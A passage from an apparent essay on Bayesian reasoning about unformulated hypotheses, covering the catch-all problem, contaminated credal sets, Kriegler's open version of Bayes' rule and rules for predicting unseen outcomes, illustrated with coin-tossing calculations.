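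Earman was not satisfied with this account, partly because each new theory gets a smaller prior than the one before. Suppose an agent assigns a prior of 0.475 to a coin that lands heads 40% of the time, 0.475 to one that lands heads 60% of the time, and 0.05 to the catch-all. If each new theory takes half of what remains in the catch-all, the first gets 0.025 and the tenth about 0.00005. Now suppose a new theory says that the coin lands heads 80% of the time, and 80% of the tosses do land heads. This theory becomes as probable as the 60% coin after about 32 tosses if it is the first new theory, but only after about 100 if it is the tenth.

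Earman's other complaint was that shaving off doesn't change the probabilities of the old theories, whereas a scientific revolution often makes those theories less credible. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid both problems, but only by not assigning a value to the catch-all's prior.

### A hypothesis without predictions

Let C be the catch-all, τ its prior probability, and H₁, …, Hₙ the formulated hypotheses. Bayes' rule gives

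P(C | E) = τ · x(E) / [τ · x(E) + Σ P(Hᵢ) · Hᵢ(E)]

The agent can calculate each likelihood Hᵢ(E) from what Hᵢ says. The catch-all says only that the others are false. Its likelihood x(E) would have to be an average over all the hypotheses G that nobody has formulated:

x(E) = Σ v(G) · G(E)

Here v(G) is the probability of G if the catch-all is true. The agent knows neither the hypotheses in the catch-all nor their weights. Salmon called this likelihood utterly intractable, because evaluating it would be "an attempt to guess the future history of science". He noted that some hypothesis in the catch-all probably entails the evidence, but we can't infer the average likelihood from that.

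*The Appraisal of Theories* (Salmon, 1990) illustrates the difficulty with astronomy in Galileo's time. Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, which was impossible in Ptolemy's system. Nobody could see the stars shift position over the year, which was hard to explain in Copernicus's system unless the stars were immensely far away. Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles a stationary earth, predicted both observations with certainty. For an astronomer who knew only the first two systems, Tycho's was part of the catch-all. That astronomer could not have known that the catch-all contained a theory with a likelihood of 1, let alone what weight the theory deserved.

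The coin shows how much depends on the missing number. After a run of 20 tosses with 16 heads, the two formulated hypotheses have these likelihoods:

60% coin: 0.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴ ≈ 7.2 in a million

40% coin: 0.4¹⁶ × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.056 in a million

With priors of 0.475 each, they contribute about 3.46 in a million to the denominator of Bayes' rule. The catch-all contributes 0.05 · x(E).

| What the catch-all is assumed to say about the run | x(E) | Posterior of the catch-all | Posterior of the 60% coin |
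|---|---|---|---|
| It was impossible | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| It was as probable as under the 60% coin | 7.2 in a million | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| It was as probable as under the best fixed bias, 0.8 | 45 in a million | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| It was certain | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.00007 |

Any posterior in between is also possible. A likelihood of about 1 in 14,500, for example, gives the catch-all a posterior of about 0.5. The tosses and the prior of 0.05 therefore don't determine how much the agent should now distrust its list.

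The last row is an extreme case, but an undefined catch-all allows it. For any 20 tosses, some rule matches them exactly, just as a theory can be made to fit past data, and a catch-all that got credit for that rule would end up with a probability above 0.999. If the agent had to fix the catch-all's likelihoods before the tosses, it would have to divide a total probability of 1 among more than a million sequences, so it could not give every sequence a high likelihood.

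Even a posterior of 0.9999 on the catch-all gives no prediction for the next toss, because rules that fit the 20 results can continue with either heads or tails.

### Comparing only the formulated hypotheses

Salmon's solution was to avoid the catch-all by comparing theories only with each other. As in the vocal version of open-minded Bayesianism, which came later, the unknown terms cancel:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] · [H₁(E) / H₂(E)]

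In every row of the table where the 60% coin has a positive posterior, it is about 130 times as probable as the 40% coin. Salmon took the idea from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists always choose between rival theories and never fully abandon an old one until they have a replacement. On this view, the catch-all isn't a competitor, because nobody can adopt it and do research with it.

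The cancellation also removes evidence that the whole list is wrong. Suppose the 20 tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails. The 40% and 60% coins both give this run a probability of 0.24¹⁰, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was before the first toss. It would still be 1 after a million alternating tosses, so an agent that reports only ratios would report nothing unusual.

Salmon's own history of optics contains a similar case. In the early nineteenth century, the wave theory of light predicted a bright spot at the centre of a round object's shadow, and this evidence favoured waves because the particle theory could not explain it. But the physicist David Brewster had also found that a gas can block light of one very precise colour while transmitting almost identical colours on either side. Neither theory could plausibly explain the resulting dark lines in the spectrum, which later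 helped overthrow classical physics. With hindsight, Salmon wrote, "the catchall hypothesis was looking very strong at this point". His ratio could not have shown this, because it only compares how well the two theories explain the lines.

Salmon acknowledged that his formula gives only comparative evaluations. It can guide a physicist who has to decide which of two theories to work on, since that choice doesn't require either theory to be probably true. A bet does require more. Suppose somebody again offers the coin agent 0.65 for a ticket on heads. After 16 heads in 20, the two formulated coins together give heads a chance of 0.598. If c is the catch-all's posterior and h is the chance of heads if the catch-all is true, then

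chance of heads = (1 − c) · 0.598 + c · h

The ratio determines the 0.598 but doesn't determine c or h. An agent that ignores the catch-all sells, and it loses money on average if the coin lands heads 80% of the time. If c is 0.39, the agent should sell only if h is below about 0.73.

### Assigning a likelihood anyway

De Canson thinks philosophers have given up on the catch-all too quickly. We can know something about a possibility without knowing its content. Someone who receives a wrapped book may have thought only of novels and poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think the book is something else. Formulated hypotheses can also be hard to assess. De Canson imagines a non-physicist who hears of two candidate theories of fundamental physics and understands neither. For this person, "supersymmetry" and "quantum gravity" are as obscure as "some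 other theory", so obscurity can't distinguish the catch-all from formulated hypotheses.

De Canson's examples refute the claim that a catch-all can never have a reasonable probability. They help less with the coin. An agent who knows that the coin's chance of heads is neither 40% nor 60% has some reason to expect unusual frequencies. But the agent can't work out from this how probable 16 heads in 20 should be, so it has to adopt a convention to get a number.

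The table applies three conventions to the same prior of 0.05. The first gives the catch-all the average likelihood of the two formulated coins. Of the other two, one treats every sequence of tosses as equally likely, and the other treats every fixed bias as equally likely.

| Convention | Catch-all after 16 heads in 20 | Catch-all after 80 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the formulated hypotheses | 0.05 | 0.05 |
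| Every sequence equally likely | 0.014 | 0.000004 |
| Every bias equally likely | 0.12 | 0.99 |

Under the first convention, no evidence can change how much the agent doubts its list. The second convention makes the agent more confident in its list as the coin departs further from that list, even though the convention looks neutral. Treating all sequences as equally likely amounts to assuming a fair coin, and a large majority of heads is even less likely with a fair coin than with the 60% coin.

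The third convention works well here because it covers the error in the list. An agent that spreads probability over all fixed biases has in effect added every coin with a fixed bias to its hypotheses, including the 80% coin. It still has no hypothesis in which the bias drifts or depends on the previous toss.

Any convention that defines x(E) for every possible run E, with total probability 1 over the runs of each length, makes x a probability distribution like any other. The agent's beliefs then form a single prior, with 95% on the two coins and 5% on x, so the regress objection applies again. A catch-all without a likelihood avoids the objection, but then evidence can't change the catch-all's probability by any definite amount.

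### Splitting the catch-all: supersymmetry

An agent might do better by dividing "none of the above" into parts that do make predictions. In *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, Dawid and Wells (2024) analyse a case where the alternatives matter a great deal. (Richard Dawid is not the Dawid who studied well-calibrated forecasters.) Supersymmetry is the hypothesis that every known kind of elementary particle has a partner with a different spin. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find these partners, and it hasn't.

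How far confidence in supersymmetry should fall depends partly on how strong the earlier evidence was, and therefore on how probable that evidence would have been without supersymmetry. "Supersymmetry is false" is a very broad claim, but Dawid and Wells can say more about this probability once they also consider grand unification, the hypothesis that three of nature's forces are remnants of a single force.

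The mass of the Higgs boson shows why this helps. In the version of supersymmetry that they discuss, it should be below about 150 GeV. Without supersymmetry, it could be up to about 190 GeV if there is grand unification of the usual kind, and up to about 700 GeV if there isn't. The measured mass is below 150 GeV. If we spread probability evenly from zero up to each limit, a mass below 150 GeV had a probability of about 0.79 with unification but no supersymmetry, and about 0.21 with neither. A single likelihood for "no supersymmetry" would hide that difference.

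Dawid and Wells also need the probability that the forces would look unified if they were not. When physicists extrapolate the strengths of the three forces to very high energies, the values nearly meet. The calculation represents each strength by a number drawn at random between 0 and 10, and counts the forces as possibly unified if all three numbers lie within 0.42 of each other. With r = 0.42/10, the probability of this is

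3r² − 2r³ ≈ 0.005

If the numbers can go only up to 3.2, the same formula gives 0.047. Dawid and Wells prefer the lower figure but say that "no metric is technically defensible". The choice of range can matter a lot. If someone starts with 10% confidence in unification and thinks it would make the match certain, the match raises that confidence to 96% under the first range and 70% under the second.

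A random draw also leaves out any unknown theory that would make the forces meet for some other reason. Dawid and Wells do check a rival explanation for another piece of evidence, that the known matter particles fit neatly into the groups that unified theories require. They test whether mathematical consistency could force this fit. When they varied one type of charge, they found 62 consistent sets of particles, of which only 2 (about 3%) fitted. This counts against only one alternative, which somebody had already thought of.

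Dawid and Wells conclude that the collider's results should lower an optimist's confidence in supersymmetry only moderately, and should hardly change a pessimist's. Optimism and pessimism here are attitudes to how often theory building succeeds. The model shows what each attitude implies when applied coherently, but the evidence about particles doesn't establish which attitude is right. A physicist deciding whether to keep working on supersymmetry still has to judge that.

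The coin agent can split its catch-all in the same way. Suppose it gives 0.04 to "some other fixed bias", with all biases equally likely, and keeps 0.01 for everything else. If we ignore the remaining 0.01, this agent still sells tickets on heads at 0.65 after 16 heads in 20, but it buys them after 80 heads in 100. It can recover from a kind of mistake it anticipated. The remaining 0.01 has no likelihood and provides no forecast, and after the first 20 tosses its posterior could be anything from 0 to 0.9996. Kriegler (2007), in *Updating and Testing Beliefs*, accepts this and gives the unknown models a range of likelihoods instead of a single one.

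## Contaminated sets: giving the catch-all every possible distribution

A catch-all hypothesis makes no predictions, so the agent has no likelihood for it. A contaminated set avoids the need to choose one by allowing the catch-all every distribution at once. It gives weight 1 − ε to a stated model P and weight ε to the vacuous set V:

K = (1 − ε)P + εV = { (1 − ε)P + εR : R is any distribution on Ω }

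Peter Huber introduced this kind of model in 1964, for data that mostly follow a standard distribution but include a few arbitrary values. Caprio (2024), in *Optimal Transport for ε-Contaminated Credal Sets*, gives its lower and upper probabilities. If the event A is neither impossible nor certain, then

L(A) = (1 − ε) · P(A)

U(A) = (1 − ε) · P(A) + ε

An R that rules A out produces the first value, and an R that makes A certain produces the second.

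### A doubt with a number

Suppose P models a fair coin and ε is 0.05. P gives probability zero to the long-run frequency of heads being above 0.6, but under the contaminated set this event has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 0.05. So the agent will not sell a ticket on the event for less than 0.05, whereas the agent with limits of 0.4 and 0.6 would sell one for almost nothing. The claim "P is wrong" has the same lower and upper probabilities, because the catch-all distribution R can be P itself or something completely different.

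*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) mentions another reading, in which ε is the probability that the agent's source of information is unreliable. An unreliable source can still be right by luck, so the probability of an error again lies between 0 and ε.

The contaminated set therefore adds the missing doubt about P. It is weakly open-minded about every possible event in Ω, since each has an upper probability of at least ε. It doesn't account for a coin landing on its edge if Ω contains only heads and tails, because R is also a distribution on Ω.

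The set can express this doubt without containing the true distribution. Chen and colleagues use a measure of how far a distribution Q is from P:

LV(Q, P) = max over events A with P(A) > 0 of [P(A) − Q(A)] / P(A)

K contains Q only if this number is at most ε. For a single toss of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the largest value comes from tails and is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.6. For 20 tosses, it comes from 20 tails in a row and is about 0.99999999. With ε = 0.05, the 80% coin is therefore not in K and appears only as a component with 5% weight in one member.

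*Credal Learning Theory* calls it natural to assume that the true process belongs to a contaminated set. This assumption is reasonable when a small fraction of the data may be bad, but much less so when the whole model may be wrong.

The choice of ε also needs a justification. An agent that allows any ε up to 0.2 has the same credal set as one that fixes ε at 0.2, because V includes P. So the agent needs only an upper limit on ε, but that limit is still a judgement about how likely its model is to fail.

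### What the doubt costs in a bet

Under the member that contains R, a bet f is worth (1 − ε) times its expected value under P plus ε times its expected value under R. The least favourable R puts all its probability on the worst outcome, so

L(f) = (1 − ε) · E_P[f] + ε · min f

For a ticket that pays 1 on heads, this gives a buying price of 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.475 and a selling price of 0.525. If the agent starts from its original limits of 0.4 and 0.6 instead of a fair coin, the prices become 0.38 and 0.62.

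The second term can overwhelm the first when the possible loss has no limit. Suppose a shop has to decide how much stock to order and loses money for every customer it turns away. If demand could be arbitrarily large, the worst-case loss is infinite for every order, so the formula can't rank the orders. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues confine the vacuous part to a "bulk" region, which they learn from data.

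One way to build the region is to score each observation by its distance from the average and choose a cut-off so that, with high probability, the region holds at least a share 1 − γ of the true distribution. With 1,000 observations for choosing the cut-off and 95% confidence, γ is at least about 4.3%. Outside the region, the method requires a separate assumption that limits how large the losses are on average.

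The method was tested on simulated stock decisions, on California house prices where the training and test regions differed, and on online comments where the mix of demographic groups changed. It performed better on new data than the standard robust methods it was compared with, and it was faster to compute. This agent has arbitrary doubt about what happens inside the region and makes ordinary assumptions about what happens outside it.

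### Twenty tosses of a fair coin

Contamination becomes a bigger problem when the agent learns. After evidence E, the member that contains R gives A the probability

p(A | E) = [(1 − ε) · P(A and E) + ε · R(A and E)] / [(1 − ε) · P(E) + ε · R(E)]

This is lowest when R makes E certain but rules A out. Caprio gives the result:

L(A | E) = (1 − ε) · P(A and E) / [(1 − ε) · P(E) + ε]

The upper probability has an extra ε in the numerator. Together they describe a new contaminated set around the updated model P(· | E), with contamination

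ε′ = ε / [(1 − ε) · P(E) + ε]

The denominator is never more than 1, so ε′ is never smaller than ε. No evidence can reduce the agent's doubt. A fair coin gives each run of n tosses a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so the doubt grows quickly:

| Tosses | Contamination | Range for heads on the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.475 to 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.452 to 0.548 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.186 to 0.814 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.009 to 0.991 |
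| 20 | 0.99998 | 0.00001 to 0.99999 |

The table holds for every run, including runs from a fair coin. Ten heads in 20, 16 heads in 20 and strict alternation all lead to the same contamination. The agent's doubt depends on how many tosses it has seen, not on how well P fits them.

The contamination also depends on how detailed the evidence is. If the agent learns only that 10 of the 20 tosses landed heads, P(E) is about 0.18 and the contamination is 0.23. If it learns only that 16 did, the contamination is 0.92. When the agent learns only the total, a good fit gives a lower contamination than a bad one, but even exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses leaves it at 0.68.

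Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, explain that a similar effect occurs in other sets of priors because the worst prior depends on the data. Here, no R fixed before the tosses could predict every run well, but the bounds come from whichever R put all its probability on the run that occurred. Owhadi and Scovel describe the effect as an extreme form of dilation, in which conditioning makes the bounds less precise.

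The growing doubt can also make the agent abandon a good plan. Suppose it can buy a ticket on heads for 0.40 before each toss. It buys three and then refuses the fourth, whatever the results, because its price has dropped to 0.35. Judged before the first toss, buying three tickets has a worst expected profit of

0.95 × 0.3 − 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.225

Buying 20 has a worst expected profit of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 8 = 1.5. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance, like the one that gave 5% to the vacuous hypothesis in the section on infra-Bayesian learning, would keep buying. Its doubt remains but lowers the worst expected profit only from 2 to 1.5.

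### Other ways to update the contamination

A different updating rule might keep the doubt under control. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) proves that two well-known alternatives never give wider intervals than the generalized Bayes' rule. One is the geometric rule, which divides one lower probability by another. For a contaminated set, the factor 1 − ε cancels:

L(A | E) = (1 − ε) · P(A and E) / [(1 − ε) · P(E)] = P(A | E)

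The same holds for "not A", so the lower and upper probabilities are equal. A single toss removes all the agent's doubt, whichever side lands up. The other alternative, Dempster's rule, divides upper probabilities instead. On a contaminated set, it gives the same intervals as the generalized Bayes' rule.

The agent could also drop members that predicted the evidence badly, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy described as not yet worked out. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach 2021) gives a general form of it, in which the agent applies Bayes' rule only to the priors that made the evidence likely enough. But this would not remove the members that cause the trouble here, because their R predicted the run perfectly and they gave the evidence a higher probability than any other member did. Even if the agent keeps only these members, the contamination after 20 tosses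 is still 0.99998.

Some methods make ε shrink as data arrive. *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (2021) lowers ε as the number of training examples rises and relates this to Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model. For a coin, that model uses sets of beta priors like those in the section on the regress objection. With a + b = 2, the interval for heads after h heads in n tosses runs from h/(n + 2) to (h + 2)/(n + 2), which is the observed frequency with a contamination of ε = 2/(n + 2). This ε depends only on how much data the agent has, so after 20 tosses it is 0.09 even if the tosses alternated strictly between heads and tails.

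*Bayesian Robustness* (2019) applies Huber's model to each data point separately, so each observation has probability ε of coming from an arbitrary source. For a fair coin, if that source can depend on earlier tosses, the chance of heads on each toss lies between (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. A credal set built this way allows for bad data, but not for a coin biased beyond those limits.

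### A cap on the unknown models

The doubt grows without limit under the generalized Bayes' rule because the agent lets unknown models predict the evidence perfectly. Suppose instead that it allows them a likelihood of at most x. The contamination becomes

ε′ = ε · x / [(1 − ε) · P(E) + ε · x]

This is less than ε only if x is less than P(E). So the agent's doubt falls only if it assumes that no unknown model predicted the evidence as well as P did. Kriegler developed an "open version of Bayes' rule" that includes such an assumption when the known models fit well and drops it when they don't.

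The method is for computer models of systems such as the climate, where an analyst has a family of known models with parameter θ. Kriegler calls a model accurate if its errors on the quantity of interest are independent Gaussian noise. The accurate model may or may not be in the family. The analyst gives the known family a total weight p₀, such as 0.95, and a vacuous belief gets the rest. After the data, the belief about θ is a contaminated set around the ordinary Bayesian posterior:

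(1 − ε) · ordinary posterior + ε · (every distribution over θ)

ε = (1 − p₀) · λ / [p₀ · m + (1 − p₀) · λ]

Here m is the average likelihood of the known models, and λ is the highest likelihood that the analyst allows an unknown model, both divided by the likelihood of the best known model. If there is only one known model, m is 1, and allowing an unknown model to predict the data perfectly then gives the earlier formula that produced 0.99998.

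To choose λ, Kriegler considers how well an accurate model would fit. Divide each of its errors by the standard deviation of the noise, square the results and add them up. For an accurate model, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent Gaussian variables, with n − 1 degrees of freedom for n observations. Let q be the value that the sum stays below with 99% probability, and let s be the same sum for the best known model. Under Gaussian noise, a model's likelihood is proportional to e raised to minus half its sum, so

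λ = exp(−q/2) / exp(−s/2) = exp[(s − q)/2]

The unknown model is therefore assigned only a rather poor fit, one that 99% of accurate models would exceed. The doubt shrinks if the best known model fits better than that (λ below 1) and grows if it fits worse (λ above 1).

The contamination rises abruptly as the sum increases. With 100 observations and a single known model, q is about 134.6. A sum of 99, which is typical of an accurate model, gives a contamination of about one in a billion. A sum of 130 gives 0.005, 140 gives 0.43 and 150 gives 0.99. The starting weight p₀ matters little unless it is very close to 0 or 1.

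A rough adaptation to the coin shows the difference from the generalized Bayes' rule. For h heads in n tosses of a fair coin, the quantity (h − n/2)²/(n/4) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a 99% quantile of about 6.63. Using these in place of s and q, with ε = 0.05 at the start, gives:

| Evidence | Contamination without a cap | Contamination with the cap |
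|---|---|---|
| 10 heads in 20, in no clear order | 0.99998 | 0.002 |
| 10 heads in 20, strictly alternating | 0.99998 | 0.002 |
| 16 heads in 20 | 0.99998 | 0.07 |
| 80 heads in 100 | almost 1 | 0.99999 |

With the cap, the agent becomes more confident in a fair coin when the number of heads is close to half. After 16 heads in 20, its upper probability for heads is 0.53, so it would still sell tickets at 0.65. After 80 heads in 100, it stops selling. It doesn't start buying, because the cap can show that its model fails but doesn't provide a better one. It also misses the alternating pattern, since the quantity it checks depends only on the number of heads.

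### The experiment with four processes

Kriegler tested the rule on autoregressive processes, in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus fresh noise. The known models used only the previous value:

X_t = a · X_{t−1} + noise

The prior spread its weight evenly over values of a from −0.995 to 0.995. The real processes also used the value before that:

X_t = 0.866 · X_{t−1} + b · X_{t−2} + noise

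The four processes had b equal to 0, 0.06, −0.3 and −0.9. Kriegler generated 200 series of 5,000 observations from each. The goal was to predict the long-run distribution of X, especially its tails, the extreme values on either side. For each process, some value of a gives exactly the right long-run distribution, even though the model is wrong about how one value leads to the next.

| b | Value of a with the right long-run distribution | Where ordinary updating settles | Contamination under the open rule |
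|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.866 | 0.866 | Falls to zero at once |
| 0.06 | 0.922 | 0.92 | Falls to zero at once |
| −0.3 | 0.703 | about 0.67 | Rises slowly and unsteadily |
| −0.9 | 0.922 | about 0.46 | Reaches one within 100 observations |

In the last case, an agent that updates in the ordinary way becomes very confident in the wrong value. With noise of standard deviation 1, the standard deviation is about 2.6 for the real process but only 1.1 for a model with a = 0.46. Values more than 5 units from zero occur about 5% of the time, but the model gives them a probability of less than 1 in 100,000. More data make the agent more confident in this prediction.

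The open rule, with p₀ = 0.95 and the 99% quantile, detected the problem early. In one series with b = −0.9, the contamination was 0.042 after 20 observations, 0.086 after 40, 0.467 after 60 and 1 after 80. By then, the predicted range contained the whole true distribution but was so wide that the models had lost their predictive power. Kriegler regards this as a signal that the analyst should look for new models, such as those that use the last two values.

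The case with b = −0.3 was harder. The error of the best known model stayed close to the cut-off, and in some series the contamination fluctuated strongly for up to 4,000 observations. Kriegler offers a softer version of λ whose exponent grows more slowly with the number of observations. This version is steadier but takes longer to detect that the models are wrong. Kriegler says the choice between the two versions depends on the application.

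### A test by the back door

Kriegler acknowledges that using the quantile brings classical statistics into a Bayesian method "through the backdoor". With many observations, the rule amounts to a hypothesis test on the best known model. The model keeps almost all its credibility if it passes and loses almost all of it if it fails.

The test can also lower the contamination below its starting value of 0.05, which updating the original set could not do. Kriegler first defines the upper limit of λ as the highest likelihood among all models, known and unknown, divided by that of the best known model. This ratio can't be less than 1, because the best known model is among them, and with λ at 1 or more the contamination would never fall below 0.05. The estimate that replaces the ratio does fall below 1, which is why the contamination vanished in the two easy cases. The agent's renewed confidence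 therefore comes from the test and not from conditioning its credal set.

Kriegler worries that the rule may be too strict in practice, because it may reject every model whose errors aren't Gaussian noise. Changes in how people measured temperature, for instance, can leave systematic errors in the record, and these could cause a useful climate model to fail. Kriegler suggests that in such cases the analyst may have to model the errors explicitly, as Goldstein and Rougier proposed, and use the open rule to check whether that has worked, although the model of the errors could also be wrong.

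Even when the contamination reaches one and the agent's belief about θ is vacuous, the predicted range covers only what some known model would predict, because θ is a parameter of the known family. In the experiment, the range contained the truth because a = 0.922 happens to give the right long-run distribution.

A different question would have shown the gap. Suppose b is −0.9 and the last two values were 3 and then 0. The real process has an expected next value of 0.866 × 0 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.7. Every known model predicts some a times the last value, which is 0, so every mixture of them also predicts 0. Even an agent that is totally uncertain about a is therefore certain that the expected value is 0, which is wrong by 2.7 times the noise.

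The same can happen with a coin. An agent that is vacuous about the coin's fixed bias will accept 0.65 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next two tosses differ, because for a bias β the probability of this is 2β(1 − β), which is never more than 1/2. If the coin strictly alternates, the agent loses 0.35 every time. Contamination with the vacuous set on Ω would avoid this loss, because that set covers every sequence of tosses and not just every bias. But at a contamination weight of one, the agent's probability of heads on any future toss would range from 0 to 1, whatever it had observed.

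### Several models and no best one

Kriegler planned to apply the open rule to a simple climate model and the twentieth-century temperature record. Climate scientists still face the problem that motivated it. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), several dozen groups run their own climate models, and how to combine the results into a single projection remains unresolved. The paper describes a proposal by Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), who argue that there is currently no best model, so scientists should use several credible ones and policymakers should recognize that each may be correct.

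That proposal treats the choice among models as ambiguous but gives no weight to the possibility that all of them are wrong. If the models share an error, a policy that does well under all of them may still fail. Adding a vacuous component with weight ε would allow for such an error, but the possible damage from climate change is so large that the worst case could dominate the comparison of policies, as unlimited demand does for the shop. The analyst would then have to decide which disasters to leave out, and couldn't determine that from the models.

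## Reserved probability for outcomes nobody has listed

A contaminated set still can't allow for a coin landing on its edge if Ω lists only heads and tails. The simplest fix is to add an outcome, "something not on the list", and reserve some probability for it. Unlike the catch-all hypothesis, this outcome can be observed, so the agent may be able to estimate its probability from how often unlisted outcomes have occurred before.

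### Three rules for the size of the reserve

Biologists have a version of this problem. Someone who has trapped 20 beetles may want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species that isn't in the trap yet. I. J. Good published a rule for this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If N₁ of the N observations are of kinds seen exactly once, then

probability of a new kind = N₁ / N

A beetle picked at random from the 20 differs in species from the other 19 only if its species occurs once in the sample, and the chance of that is N₁/20. If the next beetle reaches the trap the same way the others did, its chance of belonging to a new species should be about the same.

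Suppose that 20 tosses of a coin give 16 heads, 3 tails and 1 landing on the edge. The edge is the only outcome that occurred exactly once, so the reserve for yet another kind of landing is 1/20. If the tosses had instead given 16 heads and 4 tails, the reserve would be zero, and an agent relying on this rule would rule out a landing on the edge until it saw one.

Another family of rules always keeps something in reserve. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, describes its general form, where k is the number of kinds seen so far and n is the number of times a particular kind has occurred:

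probability of a new kind = (αk + θ) / (N + θ)

probability of that known kind = (n − α) / (N + θ)

Here 0 ≤ α < 1 and θ > −α. For positive θ, we can picture an urn that at first holds only a black ball of weight θ. Drawing the black ball represents a new outcome, and we return it with extra black weight α and a ball of a new colour with weight 1 − α. Drawing a coloured ball represents a repeat, and we return it with another ball of the same colour. Statisticians also call this the Chinese restaurant process, in which each new customer either joins an occupied table or starts a new one.

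When α = 0, the reserve is θ/(N + θ), a rule named after the geneticist Warren Ewens. If θ = 1 as well, this becomes Augustus De Morgan's 1838 rule, which Schipper considers probably the oldest explicit rule for predicting novelty.

Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model gives the reserve a range instead of a single value. For a coin, it is the set of beta priors with a fixed sum a + b. With more than two kinds, a number s plays the part of that sum, and a kind that has occurred n times has a probability between n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s). An unseen kind therefore has a probability between

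0 and s / (N + s)

Walley favoured values of 1 or 2 for s. With s = 2 and 20 observations, the range is 0 to 0.09. The agent would pay nothing for a bet on a surprise and would not sell one for less than 0.09.

The table applies these rules to the two sets of tosses and to a more varied sample of beetles.

| Rule | 16 heads, 4 tails | 16 heads, 3 tails, 1 edge | 20 beetles of 12 species, 8 of them seen once |
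|---|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing | 0 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Ewens, θ = 1 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Two-parameter, θ = 1 and α = 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.333 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet, s = 2 | 0 to 0.091 | 0 to 0.091 | 0 to 0.091 |

The Ewens rule and Walley's model use only the number of observations, so they give the same reserve for the beetles as for the coin, although a new outcome is clearly more likely with the beetles. The Good–Turing rule and the two-parameter rule also use the variety of the observations.

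Only the Good–Turing rule takes the size of the reserve entirely from the data. The others need a value for θ, α or s. Schipper proves that one can work out θ and α from an agent's choices among bets. For example, if α is 0 and the agent thinks the second observation is as likely to be new as to repeat the first, then θ must be 1. This measures the agent's opinion about novelty but doesn't show that the opinion is good.

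### What the rules assume about sampling

All three rules assume that the order of the observations doesn't matter. In the two-parameter family, this assumption is partition exchangeability. The agent can't name kinds it has never seen, but it can refer to "whatever turns up first" and ask whether that kind will turn up again. Partition exchangeability requires the probability of a pattern of repeats to depend only on how many kinds occur once, how many occur twice, and so on. If exactly two of three draws match, the odd one is equally likely to be the first, the second or the third. Under De Morgan's rule, each of these patterns has probability 1/6.

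Schipper says this is reasonable if each period's sampling follows the same procedure, as when a funding agency chooses research projects in the same way every year. It is less reasonable if the world changes. Suppose somebody tosses a coin 1,000 times on a smooth table, sees only heads and tails, and then moves to a floor with wide cracks between the boards. For the next toss, De Morgan's rule reserves a probability of about 0.001 for a new kind of landing, Walley's model reserves at most 0.002, and the Good–Turing rule reserves nothing. More tosses on the table would lower the first two figures, even though the chance of a new kind of landing on the floor would stay the same.

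A one-off event has no past observations for the rules to use. At N = 0, the Good–Turing rule divides zero by zero, and Walley's range runs from 0 to 1. The Ewens rule makes a new kind certain, because every kind is new before the first observation. The agent could treat the event as one of a series, such as all new technologies or all wars, but then the reserve depends on which series it chooses. Schipper notes that human history is short and offers limited data on creativity, and therefore treats the probabilities as personal beliefs.

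These rules also make the agent certain that new kinds will never stop appearing. Under the two-parameter rule, the reserve never falls below (α + θ)/(N + θ) once something has been observed, and this bound shrinks so slowly that its sum over all N is infinite. With De Morgan's rule, an agent that has seen 20 tosses expects about 11 new kinds of landing in the rest of the first million, and it gives probability zero to the hypothesis that heads, tails and edge are the complete list. The reserve allows for a missing outcome but doesn't make the agent doubt its assumptions about sampling. The agent is still certain that the frequency of each kind will settle down, so it rules out the doubling runs, just as the agent with Laplace's prior did.

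### The value of an unnamed consequence

To decide, an agent also needs to know how good or bad a surprise would be. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) gives a theory in which the agent assigns a value to a consequence that it can't describe and that may not exist.

In one example, a patient chooses between two medications for the same condition. The old one has been in use for years. The new one did better in tests but might have long-term side effects that nobody has thought of. Each medication can lead to success, failure or x, where x means "none of the above". A state of the world specifies each medication's outcome, so there are nine states, four of which don't involve x.

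The agent maximizes expected utility over all nine states, using a utility u(x) for the unnamed consequence. Suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0. The old medication succeeds with probability 0.6 and never leads to x. The new one succeeds with probability 0.7, fails with probability 0.25 and leads to x with probability 0.05. Their values are

old medication: 0.6

new medication: 0.7 + 0.05 · u(x)

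The patient should choose the old medication only if u(x) is below −2, so knowing that the chance of a surprise is 5% isn't enough to decide between the two medications. An agent that ignored x and rescaled the other probabilities would give the new medication a 74% chance of success and choose it whatever the value of u(x).

Karni and Vierø derive u(x) from choices, but they allow only bets that somebody could settle. Nobody can deliver "something not on the list" in a state where nothing new turns up, so they allow bets to pay x only in states where something new does. Suppose that, if a surprise occurs, the patient would be indifferent between an ordinary failure and a gamble with a 1/3 chance of x and a 2/3 chance of success. Then u(x) must be −2, because 1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × 1 = 0.

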